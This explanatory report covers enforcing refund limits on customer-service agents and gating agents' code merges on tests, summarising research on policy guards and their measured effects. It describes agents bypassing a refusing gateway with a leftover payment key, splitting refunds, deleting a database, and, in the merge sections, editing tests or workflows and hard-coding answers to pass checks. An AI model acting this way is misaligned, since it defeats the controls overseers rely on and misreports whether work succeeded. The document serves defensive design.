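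| Time to check a call | Under 1 ms, unless the policy consults a language model | Median under 1 ms | No figure published, but tracing slowed the tests |

#### Sapien

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write a policy as a pattern of permitted tool calls. A dot means "and then", the @ sign saves a call and its result under a name, and PREDICATE refers to a Python function that accepts or rejects an argument. "Verify before refund" could look like this:

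```
check_identity@who . get_order@order . refund_history@past .
  refund(order_id=PREDICATE(own_order),
         cents=PREDICATE(within_limits))

def own_order(order_id):
    return (who.result["status"] == "verified"
            and order.result["customer"] == who.result["customer"]
            and order_id == order.result["id"])

def within_limits(cents):
    return (0 < cents <= 10000
            and past.result["cents_30_days"] + cents <= 20000)
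```

If the agent starts with the refund, Sapien blocks it because the pattern begins with check_identity. Sapien also blocks a second refund because the pattern contains only one. The example assumes that check_identity and refund_history take no arguments and report on whoever is logged in to the current session. If the agent could choose whose history to look up, it could pick a customer with no refunds. Sapien also doesn't restrict arguments that the pattern doesn't mention, so a real policy would have to fix the currency and the destination of the money.

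A strict sequence can block honest customers. If the identity check fails and the customer then logs in properly, the agent can't check again, because the pattern is already past that step. The policy also doesn't handle simultaneous calls. It compares the refund amount with a history that may be out of date by the time the shop pays, so the refund service still needs to reserve the money.

Sapien normally has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's request. A shop shouldn't use it that way, because the customer is the user and Sapien is designed to treat the user's request as trusted. A request for a $1,000 refund could therefore produce a policy that permits one. The shop would have to write a fixed policy in Sapien's policy language instead.

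In unusually demanding tests, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Across four models, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, while simple lists of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks whose attacks use tools that the task itself needs, Sapien's policies ruled out 65% and the lists 32% in tests with one model. Most of the remaining attacks relied on content, such as a false statement in a message, which no check on amounts or recipients would catch.

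The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a policy than without one. Writing the policy took 43–100 seconds per task, which would be too slow for a customer chat, but a fixed policy avoids that delay.

#### FORGE

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from recorded ones. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to those that may have influenced it. A rule can therefore require that an approval came before an action and belongs to the same chain of events.

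FORGE can also add up amounts. In a trial with a coding assistant, Palumbo and colleagues blocked further edits once the edits awaiting a security scan exceeded 1,000 lines. A shop that copied this rule for refunds could exceed its limit, because the rule adds up past edits and leaves out the new one. With a $200 limit, the past total before a third $90 refund is $180, so the agent would pay it and reach $270. The shop's rule has to add the requested refund to the past total before checking the limit.

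FORGE can also miss refunds made in other chats. Before deciding on a call, it waits until its records include everything that could have influenced that call, but a refund in a separate chat had no influence on it, so it may not be in the records yet. The 30-day total should come from the shop's payment database, which FORGE's rules can query through external functions.

Palumbo and colleagues ran three models on 164 τ²-bench tasks, four times each, with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in airline trials and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail trials. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked something, which suggests that its explanations helped the agents correct themselves. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse with FORGE in both domains. FORGE added less than 7% to the running time.

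The same study shows why a test of "verify before refund" must check the order of events. Without FORGE, agents looked up products before authenticating the customer in 17 retail trials. The benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks because it mainly scores the final state of the database.

Stricter rules can reduce task completion far more. On AgentDojo, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so the 30-day window and the expiry of an identity check need explicit timestamps. FORGE can't block an action that reaches the outside world by a route it doesn't monitor.

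#### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. For example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report, but if it then copies a confidential file over the report, Tether marks the report as sensitive and blocks the same upload command.

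The policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their test policy for call sequences of any length, including that secret data never reaches the agent. For a refund policy, the equivalent would be a proof that no sequence of calls can refund a customer more than $200. Tether can't yet express that limit because support for counts and rate limits is future work.

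In tests on two sets of recorded agent runs, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language model reviewing the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 92% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose actions it can trace, which excludes work in databases and background processes. The researchers also refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so Tether might miss some attacks in a new set.

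Proofs didn't protect Tether from incorrect information. When the researchers had another agent attack an early version, 40% of its attacks succeeded. The tracing component missed things such as hard links (second names for the same file), so the policy engine had an incomplete record of what the commands had done. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attacks succeeded.

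## Where is the rule enforced, and what happens to a refused call?

Even with reliable records, REFUND can stop only the calls that reach it. A shop can put the rule in the model's instructions, in the program that runs the agent, in a gateway or in the payment service. The last three are enforcement points, where software holds a call until the policy returns a decision. A rule that exists only in the instructions can't hold a call, so it works only when the model follows it.

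### Four places for one rule

| Place | Information available | Guarantee | Route left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The conversation and the results of earlier calls | None | Every tool the agent has |
| Agent's own program | The conversation and every call made through the program | The program won't run a forbidden call, provided the agent can't alter the program | Shell commands and other programs that can reach the payment service |
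| Gateway | The caller's login token, the tool, its arguments and, in some products, earlier calls | No forbidden call gets through the gateway | Any key that works without the gateway |
| Payment service | The amount, the key and the number of recent requests | No forbidden refund leaves this account, whichever program asked for it | Keys that the rule doesn't cover, and other ways of giving money away, such as vouchers |

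A rule like "never refund more than $100 without approval" takes a minute to add to the agent's instructions, and the model will usually follow it. But Palumbo and colleagues class such instructions as best-effort, with no formal guarantee. A dishonest customer can try to persuade the same model that has to apply the rule. The rule is still worth including in the instructions when the shop enforces the limit elsewhere, because the agent can then tell a customer at the start that a $250 refund will take longer.

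*Agentao* describes a check inside the agent's own program. When the model proposes an action, the program compares it with the current permission mode, asks for confirmation if necessary and records the outcome. *Agentao* offers no formal safety guarantee. This kind of check can use the whole conversation, but it often runs on the same computer as the agent's tools, so an agent that can run shell commands might change the program's settings, or find the payment key and contact the payment service directly. For the same reason, the guarantees of Palumbo and colleagues don't hold if the policy lets the agent change the policy or the software that enforces it. A shop with several agents also has to update the refund limit in each program.

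A gateway avoids both problems. AWS runs AgentCore's checks outside the agent's code, so they don't depend on how developers built the agent, and one set of rules can cover all of a company's agents. However, AgentCore checks only the traffic that goes through its gateways. For example, a developer might give the agent a payment key during early testing and never remove it. If the gateway later refuses a $250 refund, the agent could write a short script that sends the same refund straight to the payment service. Because the key is valid, the service would pay the refund, even though the gateway's log would show it as refused.

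The shop should therefore store the payment key where only the refund tool behind the gateway can read it, and cancel any older keys. It can test this by trying to issue a refund from the agent's computer without going through the gateway, which should fail.

A rule at the payment service covers both the script and the refund tool, because both need that service to move the money. But the service has less information. None of the conditions that Stripe offers shows whether the customer has logged in, so Stripe can't tell a verified customer's $80 refund from an unverified one's, though it can hold the $250 refund. A rule for agent-tagged keys also doesn't apply if the agent uses an employee's key. In Amazon's own systems, each agent has its own identity and the logs record which employee it acted for, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because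 humans stop paying attention*.

A shop can sensibly enforce REFUND at both the gateway and the payment service. The gateway checks identity and past refunds, and the payment service holds any refund over $100 in case a call bypasses the gateway. A refund has to pass both, so the stricter limit applies. If the shop raises the limit to $150 at the gateway but not at the payment service, refunds between $100 and $150 will still wait for a person.

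### Instructions alone compared with a gate

The best evidence on whether a separate check is worthwhile comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench and the source of the customer-service tasks in the NOMOS and FORGE tests. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent under test gets a written company policy and tools that read and change a database. The score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state. τ²-bench has 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. The agent always has the policy in its instructions, so a run without any added check shows how well instructions work alone.

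Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to the airline tasks. Each gate is a small piece of ordinary code that compares a proposed call with the database and either lets it through or returns a reason for refusing. The gates block:

- cancellations that the fare rules don't allow
- baggage changes with the wrong price or allowance
- any change to the number of passengers
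- changes to a record that the agent hasn't read first

With gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. Fifteen further runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated share of tasks that the agent would complete five times out of five also rose, from 8% to 26%. With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat that test, and the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points.

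For *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules covering all three τ²-bench domains in Lean 4, the language of Tether's policy engine. They proved that LeanGuard's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. They also tested five Qwen models, small enough to run without a large data centre, on 278 tasks each. The agents made no forbidden changes to the database with LeanGuard, compared with at least 33, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without it.

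That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. They also had a language model judge the conversations against the benchmark's full written policy. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% when LeanGuard refused calls and gave a reason. The judge was one of the five tested models, and it made mistakes, such as objecting to 18 activations of roaming for customers who were abroad according to the system's records. Other objections identified real gaps, such as requirements that the 45 rules don't cover.

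A violation in 2% of conversations also seems far too low compared with the results for NOMOS, where 66.3% of the airline agent's changes broke the policy. Much of the difference probably comes from consent, which Sankar and colleagues left out of that count because they couldn't check it in recordings of the unguarded runs. Of the 1,702 calls LeanGuard stopped, 338 were changes the customer hadn't confirmed.

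Both studies compare ordinary instructions with the same instructions plus a gate. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether stressing the relevant rules in the instructions would have worked as well. Stressing the rules couldn't have helped in one of their tasks, where the customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The model can apply the right rule to the customer's false information, whereas the gate reads the database. The agent handled that task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

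A check outside the model can still work poorly. Sankar and colleagues also tested two other systems on the same tasks: ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to judge calls, and Progent, which uses symbolic rules. Forbidden changes occurred in 1.6% of conversations with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% without a guard. Neither difference was statistically significant. LeanGuard's own rules again defined which changes were forbidden.

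A shop also has to decide what happens when the check breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if the check's code crashes, which avoids wrongful refusals. LeanGuard refuses the call if a fact it needs is missing or malformed. For refunds, refusing the call is better, since otherwise a customer could get past the limit by sending a message that crashes the check.

### When blocking a call raises task success

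An agent can complete more tasks when software gates block some of its actions. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to how the tools handle forbidden requests. The airline's cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. The agent gets no error, tells the customer that the cancellation succeeded, and fails the task because the database is now wrong. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures without the gates, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. If a gate refuses the cancellation, the reservation stays intact and the agent can still reach the correct result.

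By contrast, the benchmark's retail tool for cancelling an order already checks that the order is pending and the reason is valid, so a forbidden request fails with an error and a gate can only repeat the check. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64 when gates were added. The difference could be chance, but the researchers traced most of it to a faulty gate that blocked corrected requests.

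Three other systems tested on these tasks show the same contrast between the two domains.

| System | Change in airline success | Change in retail success |
|---|---|---|
| Four gates, with gpt-4o-mini in the airline tasks | +12.4 points | −4.7 points (eight tasks) |
| LeanGuard, with reasons for refusals | +2.4 points | −7.9 points |
| FORGE | +6.8 points | +1.1 points |
| NOMOS | +8.4 points | −2.2 points |

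Some of these changes could be chance, and the systems used different models and rules. Still, the airline result is better than the retail result in all four cases, which fits the explanation. LeanGuard's loss in retail may also come from a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once. That rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 158 of the calls LeanGuard stopped broke it.

A payment service that refunds any valid order on request resembles the airline tool. The service has no information about the shop's limit or the customer's login unless the shop adds a check, so a rule like REFUND should benefit from a gate.

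Blocking lowers task success when the rule is wrong. The airline baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. All 161 refusals by the cancellation gate were correct, and Reddy and colleagues credit it with nearly all of the gain. But their data support this only weakly, because success fell by 2 points when they removed the cancellation gate from a set of five and rose by 3 to 6 points when they removed any one of the others.

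Blocking also lowers success when the customer needs the action and the agent has no permitted way to do it. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with a policy that let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in the user's own request fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. About half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which LeanGuard had blocked the patient's registration. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require a change, the agents completed about 75% of them with or without LeanGuard, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

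### What the agent does after a refusal

A refusal ends the call, but the agent still has to handle the customer's request. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described the risk in an interview with The Register. According to the French technology site Clubic's account of the interview, an agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete it as a step towards that goal, even though nobody has attacked or tricked the agent. If the system refuses without an explanation, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine said that agents do much better when they are told why the action is forbidden, in this case because it would affect a system in use. He also recommends putting the restriction in the original instructions, phrased as something to do. He gave no figures, and Amazon sells software for controlling agents.

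Sankar and colleagues measured the effect of explaining a refusal to the agent. In one set of runs, the agent learned only that the call hadn't run. In another, it also got the name of the broken rule and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that LeanGuard stopped | 983 | 719 |
| Refusals after which the agent next tried the same call and failed again | 30% | 22% |
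| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Giving agents a reason for the refusal reduced pointless repetition, and more agents met the missing requirement and tried again. The gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. Unguarded agents completed 72.7% of tasks, and only refusals without a reason caused a statistically significant drop from that rate. Four of the five models did better with a reason. The largest model did worse, but in most of the tasks that accounted for its decline, the agent never received a refusal.

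Even when the refusal gave a reason, agents properly carried out only 9% of the refused actions, though some of the others should never be carried out at all. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 refusals by what the agent needed to do next, and each group has a close equivalent in REFUND.

| What the refused call needed | Refusals | Equivalent in REFUND | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
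| A different tool | 534 | The agent tries to pay $250 with the refund tool | Use request_refund |
| An earlier step | 298 | The customer hasn't logged in | Ask her to log in |
| Different arguments | 252 | The refund is addressed to a new card | Use the original card |
| The customer's approval | 185 | The customer hasn't agreed to a partial refund | Ask her |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | The shop has already refunded the order | Tell her so |
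| Nothing, because the policy forbids it | 153 | The return period is over | Explain, and offer an employee |

A refusal message is more useful if it covers the last column as well as the limit. An agent told only that "$250 is over the $100 limit" could split the refund into three smaller ones, a workaround like those Brandwine described. The 30-day total would stop that, but "send this refund to request_refund" also gives the agent a permitted way forward. The message shouldn't include details of the shop's fraud checks, since the agent may repeat it to the customer.

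Some agents don't recover from a refusal even with an explanation. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues saw the agent run into the same gate repeatedly and fail all five attempts. The software that runs the agent should count refusals and pass the conversation to an employee after, say, three for the same request.

When a refused call needs different arguments, software can sometimes find them. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that tries small changes to a refused call and proves that the policy allows the result. On recordings of the 252 such refusals, it found a permitted version for 88, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of those, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on completed tasks is unknown. A shop would also have to limit which arguments the search may change, because correcting the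 payment method is harmless but cutting a $250 refund to $100 to satisfy the policy would cheat the customer.

### A $250 refund at Stripe

When the decision is "require approval", Stripe can hold the call at the payment service. To set this up for REFUND, an administrator would create a rule that holds new refunds when the amount exceeds $100 and the request comes from an agent-tagged key. A refund of exactly $100 goes through, as REFUND intends. The rule needs to join the two conditions with "and", because with "or" Stripe would also hold the agent's $5 refunds and every employee refund over $100.

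A verified customer's $250 refund then takes this course:

1. The refund tool sends the request with the agent's key.
2. Stripe makes no payment. It returns an error called `approval_required` and files a request for approval.
3. The shop's software can attach a justification.
4. A designated reviewer, who can't be the requester, approves or denies the refund on Stripe's website or in its mobile app.
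5. If the reviewer approves, Stripe issues the refund without another call from the agent. If she denies it, nothing changes. After 14 days without approval, the request expires.

In the Cedar version of REFUND, the agent had to file the request itself and could fail to do so, whereas Stripe files it automatically. If the reviewer reads only the agent's summary as the justification, they get the story that the customer told the agent. The shop's software could attach the order record instead.

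A model may treat the `approval_required` error as a failure and try again. If each attempt creates its own request, two reviewers could approve the same refund. The refund tool should replace the error with "waiting for approval, do not repeat" and refuse further calls for that claim. Stripe notifies the shop's software when a reviewer decides, when the request expires and when the refund succeeds or fails, so the customer doesn't have to keep asking.

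A shop can name individual reviewers or everyone with a certain role, but only reviewers named individually get an email. A request assigned to the whole support team can therefore easily sit unread.

Stripe's request-rate condition can catch an agent that suddenly issues fifty refunds in an hour, but it only counts requests, so it can't replace a limit of $200 per customer. Only one active rule can apply to an action, and each rule either requires approval or blocks the action. The shop therefore can't have Stripe require approval for refunds above $100 and block those above $1,000.

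Besides refunds, Stripe's default rules for agent-tagged keys hold subscription cancellations, outbound payments, outbound transfers, payouts and currency conversions for approval. Administrators can also require approval for changes to the approval rules, so that one person cannot remove the limit alone.

### One approval for one refund

Suppose a supervisor approves a $250 refund to Maria's card for order 4471, and the system records only "refund for Maria approved". The agent could use that record to refund $400, pay a different card or pay twice. To prevent this, the system has to record the approved action with all its details and cancel the approval after one use.

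In LeanGuard, Sankar and colleagues tie each customer's confirmation to the exact tool call, the record it affects, the state of the relevant data and the details the customer saw on the screen. Any change to the call requires a new confirmation, and on DTap a confirmation also lapses after ten minutes. The same method would suit a supervisor's approval. The details on the screen matter there because a supervisor who saw the amount but not the card number hasn't approved the card.

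Tying the approval to the data also provides the recheck that a refund needs after a long wait. LeanGuard uses a digest, a short code computed from the data the decision depends on. If an employee refunds order 4471 by bank transfer while the request is waiting, the data and the code both change. The approval no longer matches, so the second payment doesn't go out.

The shop has to choose carefully which data the digest covers. For REFUND, it should cover the amount paid, the refunds already made, the owner of the order and the card. If it also covered the customer's delivery address, a change of address could void the approval.

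Stripe completes an approved refund automatically, so in the process it describes, the shop's software can't repeat its checks between approval and payment. The reviewer has to open the order and check it. A shop with many such refunds may prefer to collect approvals in its own system, check the records again and only then contact Stripe. It would need to use a key whose refund requests Stripe's rule doesn't hold for approval, and keep that key away from the agent.

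Free-text chat is a poor way to collect approvals. In the LeanGuard tests, a language model turned the conversation into a record of consent and sometimes made mistakes, such as leaving out a spending limit the customer had set. A form with fixed fields for the order, amount and card avoids this.

### Promises

An agent can do harm without calling a tool. If it writes "I've approved your $250 refund, and you'll have it by Friday", neither the gateway nor the payment service can stop the message, because there is no tool call to refuse or payment to hold.

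Sankar and colleagues counted 289 successful attacks against LeanGuard on DTap. LeanGuard hadn't allowed a call that changed anything in any of them, and in 158 it hadn't allowed any call at all. Of the 74 successful attacks in customer service, 40 got the agent to misstate the company's policy. In customer-service and travel tasks where the harm lay only in the agent's reply, LeanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 41.0% to 30.2%, a far smaller drop than for attacks that needed a tool.

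A company can owe money for such a statement. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a refund for a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people travelling after a death in the family. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that customers could apply for the reduced fare after booking, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this.

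Moffatt claimed $880. Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but a shop that lets an agent discuss refunds should expect customers to rely on what the agent writes.

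A limit on payments wouldn't have helped Air Canada, because the chatbot's mistake was in its answer. For REFUND, the shop can reduce this risk by having its software, rather than the model, send the most important messages. When the payment service confirms a refund, the software sends the customer a fixed message with the amount. When a refund is waiting for a decision, it sends a fixed message saying that none has been made. The agent can still contradict these messages, so the shop also needs to check samples of the agent's conversations for promises that no refund record supports.

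## When can passing tests decide that an agent's code may be merged?

Unlike a chat message, which takes effect as soon as the agent sends it, a code change takes effect only after a merge, which GitHub can refuse. MERGE relies on GitHub to block an agent's pull request until the required tests pass, then allows it into the shared code with no person involved. The protection this gives depends on what the tests check and who can change them.

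### From a push to a merge

Suppose a coding agent corrects a rounding error in a shop's delivery charges. On GitHub, the change takes this course:

1. The agent saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of the code with its own identifier. It pushes the commit to a branch and opens a pull request.
2. GitHub starts the project's workflows. A workflow is a file that lists commands to run, such as those that build and test the program.
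3. Each job in a workflow reports a result, and GitHub attaches it to that commit.
4. The ruleset for the shared branch names the required checks, the tests and scans that must pass. If they have all passed, GitHub allows the merge. If one has failed or hasn't reported, GitHub blocks it.

According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, only results for the latest commit count. If the agent fixes a typo after the checks pass, they have to run again. Otherwise an agent could pass the tests with a harmless commit and add a harmful one afterwards.

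GitHub counts three results as successful: "success", "neutral" and "skipped". The last of these can undermine MERGE.

| What happens | Result | Effect on MERGE |
|---|---|---|
| A filter skips the whole workflow, for example because the change touches only one folder | The check stays pending | GitHub blocks a harmless change |
| A condition in the workflow skips one job | Success | The change can merge without that test |
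| The tests fail, so a later job that depends on them doesn't run | Skipped | If only the later job is required, the change may merge with failing tests |

The last case is easy to create by accident. A team with ten test jobs may add a final job called "all tests" and require only that job to pass before a merge. If a test fails, GitHub skips the final job and may allow the merge. GitHub recommends the setting `always()`, which makes the final job run even when a test fails. The job can then check the other results and fail if any of them failed.

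A ruleset can also require that a check come from a particular app. MERGE should use this option, because otherwise another program with permission to report results could send a "success" under the check's name.

### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Two changes that are each correct on their own can break a program when combined. For example, one agent renames the function `delivery_charge` to `shipping_charge` and updates every place that uses it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a gift-wrapping page that calls `delivery_charge`. Both pull requests pass their tests because each branch is consistent on its own. After both merge, the gift-wrapping page calls a function that no longer exists.

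One remedy is to require that a branch be up to date with the target branch before it merges. The second agent then has to bring the renamed function into its branch and rerun the tests, which fail before the merge rather than after it. Each merge makes all the other open pull requests out of date, so the number of test runs grows quickly when agents open many of them. With 20 pull requests waiting, retesting all the remaining ones after each merge takes up to 210 test runs instead of 20.

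A merge queue avoids most of this work. GitHub lines up the pull requests and tests each one together with the shared code and the changes ahead of it. The workflow has to list the queue's event, `merge_group`, as a trigger. Otherwise the required check never starts and the merge fails, which is safe but can be confusing to debug.

### Approval before the tests run

GitHub treats its Copilot agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When the agent pushes a change, workflows don't run until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub says this is because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions.

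Running the agent's code can be dangerous even if the code is never merged, because a test can do anything its environment allows. If the workflow has the password to the shop's customer database, a test can read the password and send it elsewhere. An instruction hidden in a task description might lead the agent to write such a test. Even if the test then fails and GitHub blocks the merge, the test has already sent the password.

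Administrators have been able to switch this step off since March 2026, but it is still on by default. If the tests take ten minutes and the agent needs four attempts, it can finish in 40 minutes without the step. If a person takes an hour to click each time, the same work takes four hours and 40 minutes. Copilot can run tests in its own environment, which reduces the number of rounds, but the required checks still have to run on GitHub.

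Skipping the approval is reasonable when the test workflow has no production passwords and has permission only to read the code. The shop can keep its secrets in a separate workflow that installs the program after a merge. But the agent's code can then reach those secrets once it is merged. If MERGE also lets the change in without review, the code runs with full access before anyone has looked at it. A shop that drops the first approval should therefore be stricter about which changes may merge on tests alone.

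The click also helps only if the person first checks the workflow files, the tests and any scripts these call, because those determine what will run.

### When the agent can change its own exam

An agent with a failing test can correct the code, but it can also delete the test, change the expected answer, or add a condition to the workflow so that GitHub skips the test job and reports success. The last three make the required check pass without showing that the code works. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this circular verification, because the pull request alters the process that is supposed to validate it. When an attacker changes a workflow to run his own commands, security specialists call it poisoned pipeline execution.

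Even if the workflow file is protected, an agent could make the checks pass by changing other files. An example workflow in GitHub's documentation runs `npm test`, but the project's `package.json` defines what that command does. An agent could redefine it to print "OK" and stop. The same workflow builds the program only if `package.json` contains a build command, so deleting that command makes the build step pass.

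| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve changes to workflow files | A pull request that rewrites its own checks | Changes to scripts and settings that the workflow uses |
| The required workflow sits in another repository, which the agent can't change | The same, without a reviewer | The same scripts and settings, unless the workflow brings its own |
| The workflow runs the shared branch's copy of the existing tests | Deleted or weakened tests | Code that recognises a test and gives it the expected answer |
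| A person reviews every change to existing tests | Weakened tests, while allowing legitimate changes | The reviewer's mistakes |

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend the first remedy. They want at least one person other than the author to approve changes in workflow and infrastructure folders, and they want automatic merging turned off for those changes. GitHub's required reviewer rule can enforce the approval requirement by file path.

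The rule for reviewing tests should be narrower, because a good agent adds tests with almost every feature. If each new test needed a reviewer, MERGE would rarely merge anything alone. A workable compromise is to let the agent add test files freely but have a person review changes and deletions. Shared test settings should also be on the protected list, because a new settings file can make the test program skip half the tests.

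### How often these changes merge unreviewed

Soualhi and Suleiman also measured how often people look at such changes. They collected 26,999 merged pull requests from two public datasets, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. All were opened in June or July 2025 in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and its infrastructure (workflows, containers or server settings). More than 70% of these mixed changes modified the workflows that test or install the program.

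Mixed changes tend to be larger, and size alone could affect review, so the researchers paired each one with an application-only change by the same agent, in a similar part of a project, with the same family of programming languages and a similar number of application files. Either both changes in a pair included tests or neither did. The table gives the share that merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author.

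| | Application only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| Humans, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Changes that touched infrastructure were slightly more likely to be reviewed in one dataset and apparently less likely in the other, though the second difference falls just short of statistical significance. The gap between agents and humans is clearer. The agents' unreviewed mixed changes took a median of about half an hour to merge.

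One explanation might be that project owners use agents for their own work and see no need to review it. The researchers tested this on 2,232 pull requests of all kinds from contributors without write access. Reviewers responded to 82.7% of the humans' pull requests and 63.6% of the agents', which is 19 percentage points, or about a quarter, lower. After adjustment for size, tests and project popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents, a figure that sounds larger because it compares odds rather than shares.

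The data includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out reviews of agent changes that were rejected. If there were many of these, they could explain part of the gap. A maintainer may also read a change and merge it without commenting, which counts here as no review. The agents date from mid-2025, and nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests are missing from AIDev because GitHub hadn't supplied their file lists.

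Newer data suggest that the missing rejections matter. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026, including those that never merged. Openly labelled agent changes were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge than human changes of the same type in the same project, so maintainers evidently reject some of them. But even if the true review gap is smaller, a team can't assume that somebody will notice an edited workflow unless the ruleset requires a review.

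### What a passing test shows

A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected answer for the inputs somebody chose. The code may still fail on other inputs or be too hard for another programmer to maintain.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, reports on four maintainers' reviews of 296 pull requests by AI models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in open-source software whose solutions are scored by running tests. The maintainers worked on three of the projects in that set and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. All the AI changes they reviewed for the main result had passed the tests.

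Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so they also judged 47 human changes that had been merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Against that baseline, the models' success rate was still about 24 percentage points lower by maintainers' decisions than by tests, and METR concludes that roughly half of the test-passing changes wouldn't be merged. Some had poor style, which a team might tolerate. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

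The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and each had only one attempt, while a human developer can respond to a reviewer's objections. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a 2026 agent could achieve with feedback. It is still relevant to MERGE, which merges the first version that passes. AI Beat (2026) reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has since published FrontierCode, a benchmark that scores changes by maintainers' criteria.

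Larger programs leave more room for code to pass its tests without doing what it is meant to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, a visible test might sort records and a hidden one might sort, group and filter them together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size.

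Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI call the whole gap "reward hacking", but an agent that isn't gaming the tests can also write features that fail when combined. Reward hacking is clearer in one case, where an agent asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests. Whatever the cause, the remedy for a software team is to hide some tests from the agent and ask for small pull requests.

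### Agents that cheat to pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to separate cheating from honest error. They took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions, so that no honest solution can pass. For instance, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires the function to reject 7. The agent's instructions are to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if it finds a faulty one. Any pass therefore means that the agent broke its instructions, perhaps by adding a line that makes the function reject 7.

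GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected answer had been altered, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. In short programming puzzles with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared as equal to anything, or code that counted a test's calls to a function and changed the answer on the second call.

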